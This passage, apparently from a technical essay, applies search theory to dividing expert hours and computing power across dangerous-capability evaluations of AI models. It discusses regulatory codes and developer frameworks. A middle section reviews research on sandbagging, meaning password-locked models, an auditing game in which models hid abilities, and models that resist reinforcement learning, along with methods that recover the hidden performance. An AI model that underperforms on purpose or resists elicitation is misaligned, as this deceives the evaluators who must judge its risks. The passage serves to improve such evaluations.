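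The same method applies to agent tools. Suppose there is a 50% chance that poor instructions are hiding a capability, a 30% chance that missing tools are, and a 20% chance that trained underperformance is. Suppose also that only prompting fixes the first, at a rate of 1.0, only tools fix the second, at 0.5, and only fine-tuning fixes the third, at 0.8. Each cause can then be treated as a separate domain. The best division of 3 units is about 1.6 for prompting, 0.8 for tools and 0.6 for fine-tuning, which finds the capability 57% of the time, compared with 48% for prompting alone.

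The sum assumes one cause at a time, but a model might both refuse a task and lack the tools for it. In that case, neither removing the refusal nor improving the scaffold would reveal anything on its own. The evaluator should list this combination as a separate cause, with a rate of zero for each method alone and a positive rate for a fine-tuned model running in the scaffold.

### Experiments on deliberate underperformance

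The hardest cause to plan for is *sandbagging*, where a model does worse on a test than it could. Researchers study it mostly with *password-locked* models. Greenblatt and colleagues made these by training a model to perform at its full ability when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They know how well the model does with the password, so they can measure how much of that performance an elicitation method recovers without it.

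Fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred good answers. When the demonstrations were poor, adding more did not bring performance up to its full level. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, could still recover most of the hidden performance from fairly weak demonstrations if the researchers could recognize a good answer. How much performance fine-tuning recovers for a given effort therefore depends heavily on whether somebody can supply or judge correct answers, which is harder for a pathogen protocol than for a coding exercise.

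*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested what evaluators could do against sandbagging models in limited time. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One, Cedar, performed like a much smaller model on most tasks unless it got a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on what.

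The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named Cedar, a dishonest one, as the only model fit to deploy. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. With these, it classified two of the five correctly, including Cedar.

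That score understates how well fine-tuning works. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored all of Cedar's hidden performance on it. The team missed Oak because they ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did this after the game, a single demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging.

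Other kinds of training did much worse. Cedar improved on many tasks after training on one, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests almost eliminated refusals but did not raise the sandbaggers' scores. An evaluator should therefore use separate rates for training on the task itself, training on related tasks and anti-refusal training, instead of a single rate for "fine-tuning".

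Honest models sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch a sandbagger, but less so for an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do, since the higher score is the relevant one whether or not the model was sandbagging. The higher score is not relevant, however, if the demonstration gives away the answer. Models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

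The game doesn't give usable detection rates. Only one blue team played, it had spent 160 hours on the same models before it could train them, and both sandbaggers came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been trained to. But the game does suggest that prompting's detection rate can be close to zero for some causes of underperformance, because Cedar gained less from the blue team's prompts than some honest models did.

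Training can also miss capabilities. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while maintaining their performance on related tasks.

Newer methods intervene in a model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method that finds the direction in which this activity differs when a model is trying and when it is sandbagging. The method then sets the activity along that direction to the value it has when the model is trying. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with school science questions also worked on questions about hazardous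 biology.

However, a direction taken from a model instructed to underperform recovered roughly nothing in a model trained to underperform. The method also failed against circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% there. This is good evidence for treating each cause of hiding separately, because a method that works almost perfectly on one can be useless on another. Using a direction also requires examples of the model performing honestly, which an evaluator facing a real sandbagger may not have.

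*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares several elicitation methods on the same models. The paper's own method adjusts a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. The table gives the accuracy of two versions of one Mistral model after each kind of elicitation.

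| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 57.1% |

Worked examples scored 30 points higher than fine-tuning on the password-locked version and 32 points lower on the circuit-broken one. The ranking also changed from model to model. When the researchers simply told models to underperform on a general-knowledge test, worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score by 46 points, more than fine-tuning did, but lowered Mistral-24B's by 9. Combining methods often helped. Llama-3.3-70B scored 20% with worked examples alone and 47% when the researchers also switched off selected attention heads.

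The fine-tuning results conflict with those of Le and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning worked on password-locked models and failed on circuit-broken ones. This is possibly because Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from the general-knowledge test, and training on the wrong task can do little, as the Oak results show. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator can't expect a published rate for fine-tuning against sandbagging to hold for a new model. It is safer to try each method briefly on the model itself before committing most of the budget.

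### When hours and computing power are separate budgets

So far a single unit of effort has covered both expert time and computing power, which makes sense only if the team can trade one for the other. A team with four biologists and a fixed allocation on a computing cluster usually can't make that trade before its deadline, so it has two budgets, and each needs its own cut-off rate.

Suppose one unit of method m uses h_m units of expert time and g_m units of computing power. The derivation now has two multipliers, λ_H for expert time and λ_G for computing power. For every method in use, the marginal detection rate must equal

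λ_H h_m + λ_G g_m

and for every method left out it must be no higher. Methods that use only expert time share one cut-off, and methods that use only computing power share another. If some computing power would otherwise go unused, its cut-off is zero, and the team should run anything that has a chance of working and needs no expert time.

In the two-method example, suppose instead that the 3 units consist of 2 units of expert time, which can only be used for prompting, and 1 unit of computing power, which can only be used for fine-tuning. Detection drops from 0.826 to 0.802. It would rise at a rate of 0.133 per extra unit of computing power but only 0.064 per extra unit of expert time, so the team should ask for more computing power.

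With several domains, separate budgets can also change who works on what. Suppose a team has 2 units of expert time and 2 of computing power for cyber and biology, which have the same priors and weights as in the four-domain example. For simplicity, the exponents add within each domain. The rates are again invented:

| Domain | w p | Rate for experts | Rate for automated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
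| Biology | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The experts are equally fast in both domains, yet all of their time should go to biology and all of the computing power to cyber. That gives a harm-weighted detection of 0.81, while splitting both budgets evenly gives 0.66. The automated runs search cyber so well that they leave little for an expert to find, but they are nearly useless in biology. The team should start automated biology runs only if its computing budget exceeds about 3.1 units.

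The cut-offs are 0.110 for expert time and 0.068 for computing power, so the team would gain about 1.6 times as much from another unit of expert time as from another unit of computing power. If the team later gets money that could buy either, it can compare each gain with its price.

Fine-tuning usually takes both staff time and computing, because someone has to write the demonstrations and set up the training before a computer can run it. Taylor and colleagues' blue team missed Oak because it didn't have time to set up training on tasks that involve tools. An evaluator who counted only the computing would have thought that this training needed almost none of the budget.

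## When an even spread is wasteful and when it is right

A team that does none of these calculations can still give every domain the same number of hours. In the four-domain example, this even spread loses about a tenth of the harm-weighted detection, a fairly modest loss for a plan that needs no estimates and is easy to explain. With a smaller budget the loss can exceed a third, and in a few situations there is no loss.

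### When equal effort is the best plan

Suppose a team divides T units of effort equally among J cells, so that each cell gets T/J. No other division does better if the next hour would gain the same amount in every cell, which means that

w_j p_j a_j exp(−a_j T/J)

must be the same for all of them. For this to hold at every budget, the cells must have the same detection rate a and the same product w p. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves this for a single lost object: if every cell has the same prior and the same regular detection function, the best plan is an even one.

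Two capabilities with different priors and weights should get the same hours if prior times weight is equal and both are equally easy to find. For example, a capability with a prior of 60% and a weight of 1 should get the same hours as one with a prior of 20% and a weight of 3.

An even spread is also right when an evaluator has no idea which cells are more likely than others. If the evaluator is sure that one of two cells is much more likely but doesn't know which, the average prior is the same for both. But an evaluator who puts persuasion somewhere between 5% and 15% and cyber somewhere between 30% and 70% has a clear reason to treat them differently, even though both estimates are very uncertain.

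An even spread can also be right by coincidence, at one particular budget, when cells have different detection rates. For example, suppose w p is 0.5 in each of two cells, and their rates are 1.8 and 0.2. With a budget of 0.5 units, everything should go to the fast cell, and an even spread loses 31% of the possible detection. At about 2.75 units, an even spread is exactly right. At 8 units, it loses 7% because it gives too much to the fast cell, where little is left to find.

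An even spread is also less neutral than it looks, because it depends on how the team draws its cells. If the team splits cyber into four cells and leaves biology, AI research and persuasion whole, equal hours per cell would give cyber 343 of the 600 hours instead of 150, even though nothing about the model has changed. The optimal division also depends on the cells, but each new cell has its own prior and weight, so splitting a domain doesn't automatically increase its hours.

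### What it costs when the cells differ

An even spread can be wasteful even with only two cells. Suppose the priors are 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are equal, and the detection rate is 1 in both. With 2 units of effort, an even spread finds the target with probability 1 − exp(−1), or 0.632. The best plan puts all the effort into the first cell and finds the target with probability 0.9 × [1 − exp(−2)], or 0.778. An even spread would need about 3 units, or 51% more effort, to do as well.

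| Budget | Even spread | Best plan | Detection lost | Extra effort needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.354 | 38% | 0.37 units (75%) |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.778 | 19% | 1.01 units (51%) |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.919 | 6% | 1.02 units (26%) |
| 8 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.7% | 1.02 units (13%) |

The loss from an even spread shrinks as the budget grows because the best plan differs only in giving the first cell ln 9, or about 2.2, units before the second gets any. After that, it splits every further unit equally between them. With a budget of 2 units, the best plan spends everything on the first cell. With a budget of 8, giving the first cell those extra units matters little because both plans find nearly everything.

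When detection rates are unequal, a large budget does less to offset the waste of an even spread. In the four-domain example, the share of possible harm-weighted detection that an even spread loses falls from 32% at 100 hours to 10% at 600 and 4% at 2,400. But the extra effort it needs to match the best plan falls from 53% at 100 hours to 21% at 600, then rises to 31% at 2,400. It rises because the even spread still puts a quarter of the hours into cyber, where there is almost nothing left to find, while AI research remains poorly searched. As the budget grows without limit, the best plan approaches dividing hours in proportion to 1/a, and an even spread would need about 78% more effort to match it.

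Short evaluations therefore have the most to gain from an uneven plan, but a team with only two weeks is also the least likely to spend any of that time estimating priors. Even a rough ranking of w p a would be enough to avoid the largest losses.

### Equal effort is not equal detection

Someone who asks for even coverage may want every hazard to have the same chance of discovery, which equal hours don't provide. In the four-domain example, spending 150 hours on each domain would find a cyber capability 78% of the time but an AI research capability only 31% of the time.

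Equal detection requires the exponent a_j z_j to be the same in every cell, so effort has to be proportional to 1/a. The share for cell j is

z_j = (T / a_j) / Σ (1/a)

and the chance of finding a capability that is present is then 1 − exp(−T / Σ (1/a)) everywhere. With the example's rates, Σ (1/a) is 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 9. Six units give a chance of 0.487 in each domain, from 67 hours on cyber, 133 on biology, 267 on AI research and 133 on persuasion. The expected harm-weighted detection is 0.876, which is 17% below the optimum and also below the 0.945 from equal hours.

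In return, the team gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on its priors. No other division of the same 600 hours gives a higher chance of detection in the weakest domain, because raising the chance above 0.487 in one domain takes hours from another and lowers the chance there. This makes equal detection the right plan against an opponent who knows how the team will divide its time and hides a capability wherever the search is weakest.

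The ordinary formula gives the same answer as preparing for the worst case if the team uses a very pessimistic prior, the opponent's best strategy. An opponent who can hide one capability should choose each domain with probability proportional to 1/a: 11% for cyber, 22% for biology, 44% for AI research and 22% for persuasion. The product p a is then the same in every domain, so with equal weights the team starts work on all four at once and divides its effort in proportion to 1/a.

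This plan ignores how much harm each capability could do, and an opponent who cares about harm would exploit that. At equal detection, a hidden biology capability with a weight of 3 would escape 51% of the time, for an expected missed harm of 1.54. To limit the damage, the team should make w_j exp(−a_j z_j) equal across the domains it searches. The solution has the same form as before, with the priors gone:

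z_j = (1/a_j) ln(w_j / μ)

where μ is the expected harm missed, and any domain whose weight is below μ gets nothing. For 600 hours, μ is 0.89. Biology gets 243 hours, AI research 323, persuasion 23 and cyber only 11. The chance of finding a capability that is present is 70% in biology, 55% in AI research and 11% in the other two. If the team's original priors are right after all, this plan scores just 0.819.

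### Who could be the opponent

Most causes of hidden capabilities involve no opponent who adapts to the evaluators' plan. A missing tool or a tendency to refuse biology questions hides the same capabilities whatever the testing schedule. For these causes, the evaluators' priors are informative, and an even spread wastes budget by ignoring them.

A model that sandbags selectively, like the one in the auditing game that underperformed only on hacking, is closer to an opponent. But even this model can hide only the capabilities it has, so the prior probability that it has a given capability, such as growing pathogens, still matters. To exploit an uneven spread, the model would also need some idea of where the evaluators plan to look.

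A developer under outside scrutiny may fit the description better. If an external evaluator publishes a plan with no hours for persuasion, a developer that wants a clean result knows it can ignore persuasion. The evaluator can respond by keeping the plan private or by giving every domain enough hours that neglecting it would be risky.

An equal-detection plan also has to use the rates that apply when a model deliberately hides its capabilities, and these may be very low. If persuasion's rate fell from 0.5 to 0.05, testing for persuasion would take 444 of the 600 hours, and the chance of detection would fall to 20% for every capability. If the rate were zero, persuasion testing would take the whole budget and detect nothing. The team would then need another method, such as fine-tuning on the task itself, before equal detection could be a sensible goal.

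### When the priors are wrong

An optimal plan maximizes the detection probability computed from the searcher's own prior, which Hong calls the subjective detection probability. The true detection probability is the chance of success given where the target actually is, so it depends only on how much effort goes there and how well the sensor works there.

In the two-cell example with 2 units, the best plan has a subjective probability of 0.778. Its true probability is 0.865 if the target is in the first cell and zero if it is in the second. An even spread gives 0.632 in both cases, which has the advantage that the evaluator can report 63% without defending a prior. Hong's 2026 paper proves that the subjective and true probabilities always agree when the priors and detection functions are the same in every cell.

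Whether to concentrate the budget depends on how wrong the prior might be. The concentrated plan does better as long as the target is in the first cell more than 73% of the time. An evaluator who estimates this probability at 0.9 when it is really 0.8 should still concentrate.

Hong shows that a searcher can't instead choose the plan that maximizes the true probability, because that plan would put all the effort exactly where the target is, and a searcher who could do that wouldn't need to search. Hong's earlier paper had left this question open. It showed that for any chosen prior, another prior generally leads to a better plan against the truth. Nobody can tell beforehand which prior that is.

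Hong proves that the optimal plan's true probability of finding the target approaches one as effort grows, provided that the prior gives some weight to the target's actual location and that enough effort there would eventually succeed. The first condition fails only if the evaluator sets that location's prior to zero, so it is better to assign 1% than 0% to a capability that merely seems absurd. The second fails if the method can't overcome whatever is hiding the capability. Even when both conditions hold, the result may not help a team with a deadline, because it describes only what happens as effort grows without limit. In the four-domain example, the true chance of finding a persuasion capability stays at zero until the budget passes 1,028 hours.

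For elicitation there may be several targets or none, so the equivalent of Hong's true probability is the chance of finding each capability that the model has. The team can test a plan by keeping it fixed and changing the priors behind it. If the team's four priors carry no information and the right figure in every domain is their average, 27.5%, the "optimal" plan still scores 1.008 against 0.966 for equal hours, because it also depends heavily on the weights and detection rates. If only the persuasion prior is wrong, equal hours become the better choice once the right figure is above about 31%, three times the team's estimate.

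These calculations optimistically assume the weights and rates are right. Still, they suggest that moderately bad priors are a weak reason to abandon an uneven plan, though a better reason to make it less extreme.

### When experts disagree about the prior

Experts may give the team conflicting priors, as when one biologist thinks the model almost certainly has a capability and another doubts it. The team could average their probabilities and compute one plan, or compute a plan for each expert and average the hours. Averaging the probabilities always does at least as well when judged by the averaged prior, because the resulting plan is optimal for that prior. But Hong gives an example in which averaging the hours does better when judged against the truth.

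In the example, the target is in one of two cells. The first analyst gives cell one a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.17. The team trusts the first analyst more and uses weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The averaged prior for cell one is then 0.785. (Hong's paper prints 0.75, and its later figures don't follow from its formulas, so the table recalculates the example with a detection rate of 1 and 6 units of effort.)

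| Plan | Effort in cells one and two | Detection if in cell one | Detection if in cell two | Expected, using the averaged prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the priors | 3.65 and 2.35 | 97.4% | 90.5% | 95.9% |
| Average the plans | 4.52 and 1.48 | 98.9% | 77.1% | 94.2% |
| Even spread | 3 and 3 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Averaging the plans is better by 1.5 points if the target is in cell one, where Hong places it, but worse by more than 13 points if the target is in cell two. Under the averaged prior, averaging the plans is even worse than ignoring both analysts and splitting the effort equally.

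Averaging the plans does so badly in cell two because it favours the most certain analyst. The effort in each analyst's plan depends on the logarithm of the odds, which grows without limit as a probability approaches one. Here, a single analyst with a prior of 95.5% would have chosen the averaged plan. If the first analyst had said 99.9% instead of 99%, the averaged prior would have risen by less than a percentage point, but the averaged plan, on a large enough budget, would have matched a prior of 99.2%.

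A team should normally average the experts' probabilities and be somewhat wary of letting each expert spend their own share of the hours. Splitting the hours that way may prevent disputes, but it rewards overconfidence. But if an expert's extreme figure reflects evidence the others haven't seen, the team should openly give that expert more weight.

### The price of a minimum

A team can compromise between an optimal plan that skips persuasion and a worst-case plan that ignores the priors by setting a minimum for every domain and optimizing the rest of the budget. In the four-domain example, a 50-hour minimum for persuasion lowers the total by only about 2.4%.

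A minimum number of hours per domain is easy to audit, but a minimum chance of detection is closer to the purpose of setting a minimum. The table shows the best division of 600 hours for several guarantees. Each guarantee is the minimum chance, in any domain, of finding a capability that is present.

| Guarantee | Cyber | Biology | AI research | Persuasion | Harm-weighted detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
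| None | 169 | 236 | 195 | 0 | 1.055 |
| 30% | 159 | 216 | 154 | 71 | 1.016 |
| 40% | 132 | 162 | 204 | 102 | 0.979 |
| 48.7% | 67 | 133 | 267 | 133 | 0.876 |

(Hours are rounded.)

The first 30 points of guarantee come with a loss of 0.039. The last nine come with a loss of 0.103, mostly because AI research is slow to search and the extra hours it needs would find more in other domains. A team worried about its priors can therefore get quite a lot of protection for a small loss, but should stop well short of full equality.

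The 50 hours on persuasion are worth spending if the right prior is above about 22% instead of 10%. They also let the team tell its readers that it tested persuasion, and the result improves the prior for the next model. The calculation leaves out both benefits, which are hard to quantify.

A minimum allocation can easily be too small to be informative. Ten hours on persuasion would find an existing capability only 5% of the time, so finding nothing would lower the probability that it exists from 10% to 9.6%. The release report could still truthfully list persuasion as tested, which would probably reassure readers more than the evidence justifies. If 50 hours are not available, it is better to skip the domain and say so in the report.

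### What the rules require

A developer may have to give every domain some of its budget. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories promise to run model evaluations for each risk they identify, including some open-ended testing to catch unexpected behaviour. A plan with no hours for persuasion would be hard to reconcile with these commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2025 as the date the underlying rules take effect and August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

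The code's standard for elicitation applies to each risk separately. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques, guard against sandbagging, and at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve. They must also match the tools and scaffolds the model is likely to have in use. The evaluation team needs enough staff, computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

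Those 20 days are a period of time, not staff hours. If a developer took them to mean one specialist working full-time on each risk, four risks would take 640 hours, split evenly. That is slightly more than the whole budget in the running example.

The code leaves room for unequal effort as well. Its principle of proportionality says that the degree of scrutiny should match the risk. Signatories can skip outside evaluators for a given risk if the model is no more capable, on relevant benchmarks, than an earlier model whose risks were acceptable, and if they have no other reason to expect more danger. In search terms, a low prior earns a cell less effort. Signatories also have to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, which gives them some of what they need for p and w. (The probability of harm is not the same as the probability that the model has the capability, since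 it also depends on safeguards and on how many people would misuse the model.)

The elicitation and resources appendices call for adequate resources but don't provide a way to divide a budget that is too small to meet every standard. An outside evaluator with six weeks and a fixed contract has to make that choice, unlike a developer with adequate resources.

Developers' frameworks set minimums mainly by listing categories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's regular risk reports to cover at least known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains. It commits Anthropic to "significant effort" on investigating the case for risk but doesn't specify how much effort each category gets. Cyber offence isn't on that list, though Anthropic covers it in a separate framework written for California's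 law on frontier AI.

One passage in the policy comes close to the calculation in search theory, though informally. Automated research could be dangerous in energy, robotics or weapons development, but Anthropic focuses its evaluations on AI research for now. It gives three reasons: the domain probably suits current models' strengths (a high p), it is easier to assess than the others (a high a), and progress there could quickly bring on all the other threats (a high w).

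OpenAI comes close to giving manipulation no elicitation hours. Its governance framework describes many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, as better addressed by monitoring after release than by evaluations before it. The framework is also OpenAI's public summary of how it meets the EU code, and this preference is hard to reconcile with the code, which requires evaluations of every listed risk. There is a reasonable case for monitoring, because detecting a real influence campaign may be far easier than interpreting a laboratory measure of persuasiveness. But monitoring finds the capability only after people have started to use it, which may be tolerable for spam but much less so for a campaign in the last week of an election.

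Google DeepMind (2025) says that its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. The statement concerns governance in general, and a rule that divided hours this way would leave out both p and a. In the running example, dividing hours in proportion to harm weight would score 0.966, only slightly better than an even spread.

No developer appears to publish a rule for dividing expert hours or computing power among its categories. Outsiders mostly see a list of methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' reports with the EU standard, records details such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in weapons tests. The hours spent on each domain would be more useful for judging what a negative result means.

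Lists of categories also guarantee no budget for hazards that aren't on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored most of its twelve frameworks close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes a little further with its Research Categories, areas that don't yet qualify for full tracking but where the company is developing threat models and elicitation techniques. A team can similarly reserve a cell for open-ended testing. A fixed minimum is probably the only sensible way to set that cell's budget, because nobody can estimate a detection rate for a hazard that nobody has described.

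Cheap automated tests make all these minimums easier to meet. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep pace with frequent releases. Where an extra run costs a few dollars, a team could spread automated tests evenly across every domain and allocate its expert hours according to the marginal detection rate. The even testing would satisfy readers who want to know that the team checked every domain, as long as the team also reports how much effort it spent on each.

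## Set-up costs, thresholds and shared tools

Equalizing marginal rates is only reliable if returns diminish from the first hour, and in some domains they don't. A biology team may spend weeks writing tasks and finding specialists to grade the answers before it can test anything, and an agent may need tens of millions of tokens to finish a long attack. Early effort in such domains finds nothing, so a team that always works where the next hour gains the most will never start on them.

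Suppose the first s units of effort in a domain go on set-up. The detection function is then

d(z) = 0 up to z = s, and 1 − exp(−a(z − s)) after that

A domain that needs set-up has a marginal rate of zero at the start, which is below any cut-off, so ranking domains by starting rate gives it no hours at any budget. Equalizing marginal rates can even lead to the worst possible plan. If two domains each need 100 hours of set-up and the team has 150 hours, spending 75 hours on each leaves both marginal rates at zero and finds nothing. Spending all 150 hours on either domain would be better.

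### A measured threshold

The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network to attack), has a threshold of this kind. No model in AISI's tests completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which include reconnaissance, stealing credentials and moving between machines.

The threshold applies to finishing the attack, not to partial progress. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that the number of steps completed rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. A team that counted only finished attacks would have scored every model zero at that budget.

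Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. If 30% is the true success rate, five such runs would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Fifty runs of 10 million tokens each would use the same total, but none would succeed if the threshold holds. With only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

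Partial progress shows that a model is getting closer to finishing, but it roughly predicts whether the model can finish. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the larger budget and never finished. Kimi K3, an open-weight model tested by NIST, the US standards agency, averaged 17 and finished once in ten attempts.

A flat curve is also ambiguous. McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest models they examined on this range both levelled off before the end of the budget. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had completed most of it. On six other benchmarks, newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, so the 30 million figure will probably fall too. Evaluators should treat it as specific to this range and to the models of early 2026.

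This threshold is cheap to clear once a team knows about it. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 for runs on this range, so the main danger is that nobody thinks to raise the default token limit. When the threshold is expert work, clearing it costs much more, and the team may have to decide whether to enter the domain at all.

### Which domains to open

The team can fix this by separating the choice of which domains to open from the division of hours. It lists the possible sets of domains to open. For each set, it subtracts the set-up costs from the budget and divides the remaining hours with the usual formula. It then picks the set with the highest total. Only domains with set-up costs need this treatment. Three such domains give eight sets to compare, which a spreadsheet can handle easily.

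Suppose biology in the four-domain example needs 100 hours of set-up. The team still has 600 hours in all.

| Choice | Set-up | Cyber | Biology tests | AI research | Persuasion | Harm-weighted detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open biology | 100 | 155 | 207 | 138 | 0 | 0.956 |
| Skip biology | 0 | 216 | 0 | 384 | 0 | 0.813 |

Biology is worth opening, but a team that started from the second row and made only small changes would never discover this. Moving 10 or 100 hours into biology lowers the total. The total doesn't recover until the team has moved about 131 hours, and it peaks at about 307.

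Longer set-up leaves fewer hours for testing. With 200 hours of set-up, opening biology scores 0.842, compared with 0.813 for skipping it. The two choices score equally at about 223 hours, and above that skipping biology scores higher, even though biology has the highest harm weight.

The best plan also depends on the total budget. If biology takes 100 hours to set up, it is worth testing only when the team has more than about 334 hours. Just below that point, the best plan gives 163 hours to cyber and 171 to AI research. Just above it, the best plan spends 100 hours on biology's set-up, 122 on biology tests and 112 on cyber, and drops AI research. No single schedule is optimal at both budgets, because the team can't take back hours it has already spent on AI research. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* cites an example in Stone's book where no uniformly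 optimal plan exists, and set-up time can have the same effect. A team that faces long set-up times therefore needs a realistic estimate of its total budget before it begins.

The cut-off rate alone can't determine which capabilities to open either. If the team lowers the cut-off gradually and opens biology as soon as its total gain exceeds the cut-off rate times the total hours it needs, biology goes from no hours to about 272 at once. The total budget in use jumps from 203 hours to 474, so no cut-off produces a plan for a budget in between. Comparing the sets directly works at every budget.

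In practice, set-up can take far more than 100 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range than The Last Ones, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Even one person working full-time would spend about 800 hours in five months, more than the whole budget in the running example. Using the finished range was cheap, as GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168.

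*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run used 73.1 million tokens. The fastest run cost about $50, which would buy around 22 million tokens at the same price per token. A team that had paid for five months of construction and then capped its runs at 10 million tokens would probably have found nothing.

A team that expects to test several models can spread set-up time over all of them. In the running example, a 400-hour set-up for biology is not worthwhile for one evaluation. If two evaluations with 600 hours each split it equally, each spends 200 hours on it and scores 0.842, which makes the set-up worthwhile. This assumes that the materials stay useful. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. If one model solves a range every time, evaluators can still use that range to confirm the same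 capability in the next model, but not to measure how much further that model could go.

### What to report about a skipped domain

If biology's set-up takes 250 hours, the best plan for 600 hours skips biology. The probability that the model has the biology capability then stays at 20%, and the harm weight at 3. The report should say that biology was not tested, and should also give that probability and explain where it came from.

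The team gives persuasion no hours because it thinks the model probably lacks the capability and the harm would be fairly small, while it skips biology because the budget is too small to test it properly. A developer can reasonably accept the persuasion decision, but the biology decision is a reason to increase the budget, bring in another evaluator, or apply safeguards as though the capability were present. It also helps to state the size of the shortfall. With a 250-hour set-up, testing biology becomes worthwhile at a total budget of about 648 hours, only 48 more than the team has.

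A domain that got less effort than its threshold should count as skipped. This also applies to a promised minimum, since 50 hours on biology would not even cover the set-up. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for its tests by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve new tasks. Until such figures exist, readers at least need to know what resources the evaluators used. McFadyen and colleagues looked at how 61 sources, including developers' reports and leaderboards, described their tests, and found that 42 of the sources gave no token limit.

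An obstacle early in a test can leave a capability untested even when the budget is large. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial control systems. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the industrial equipment. The failure is therefore weak evidence of whether it could attack that equipment. An evaluator with a cell for industrial attacks should report it as mostly untested, or start a run from inside the industrial network.

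### Improve first, then search

A team can often choose how much set-up to do, whereas the cases so far have been all or nothing. Another week on a scaffold may make every later test more productive, but it leaves one less week for testing. Nakai (1987), in *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, studied this choice for an object hidden in one of several boxes. At each moment, the searcher can either look in a box or work on raising the detection rate there. The aim is to maximize the chance of finding the object by a fixed deadline.

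Nakai proved that there is always an optimal plan in which the searcher does all the improving before any searching. The proof changes the order of the work. Suppose a team tests on Monday and improves its scaffold on Tuesday. If it swaps the two days, it does the same amount of each, but the test now uses the better scaffold. Improvement never lowers a detection rate in this model, so the swap can't reduce the chance of success. Repeating such swaps moves all the improvement to the front.

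The order of work within each stage makes no difference to the result at the deadline, so the problem reduces to choosing totals. If a box gets G units of improvement and then F units of search, the chance of finding an object that is there is

1 − exp(−a(G) F)

where a(G) is the detection rate after the improvement. At the best division, another hour of improvement gains as much as another hour of search wherever the searcher does both. It also follows that the searcher should never improve a box and then leave it unsearched.

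With only one box and a budget of T, the searcher maximizes a(G)(T − G). If the rate rises in a straight line from b, gaining c for each unit of improvement, the best amount of improvement is

G = (T − b/c) / 2

as long as this is positive. Otherwise the searcher should start searching at once. A short deadline therefore favours using whatever tools already exist.

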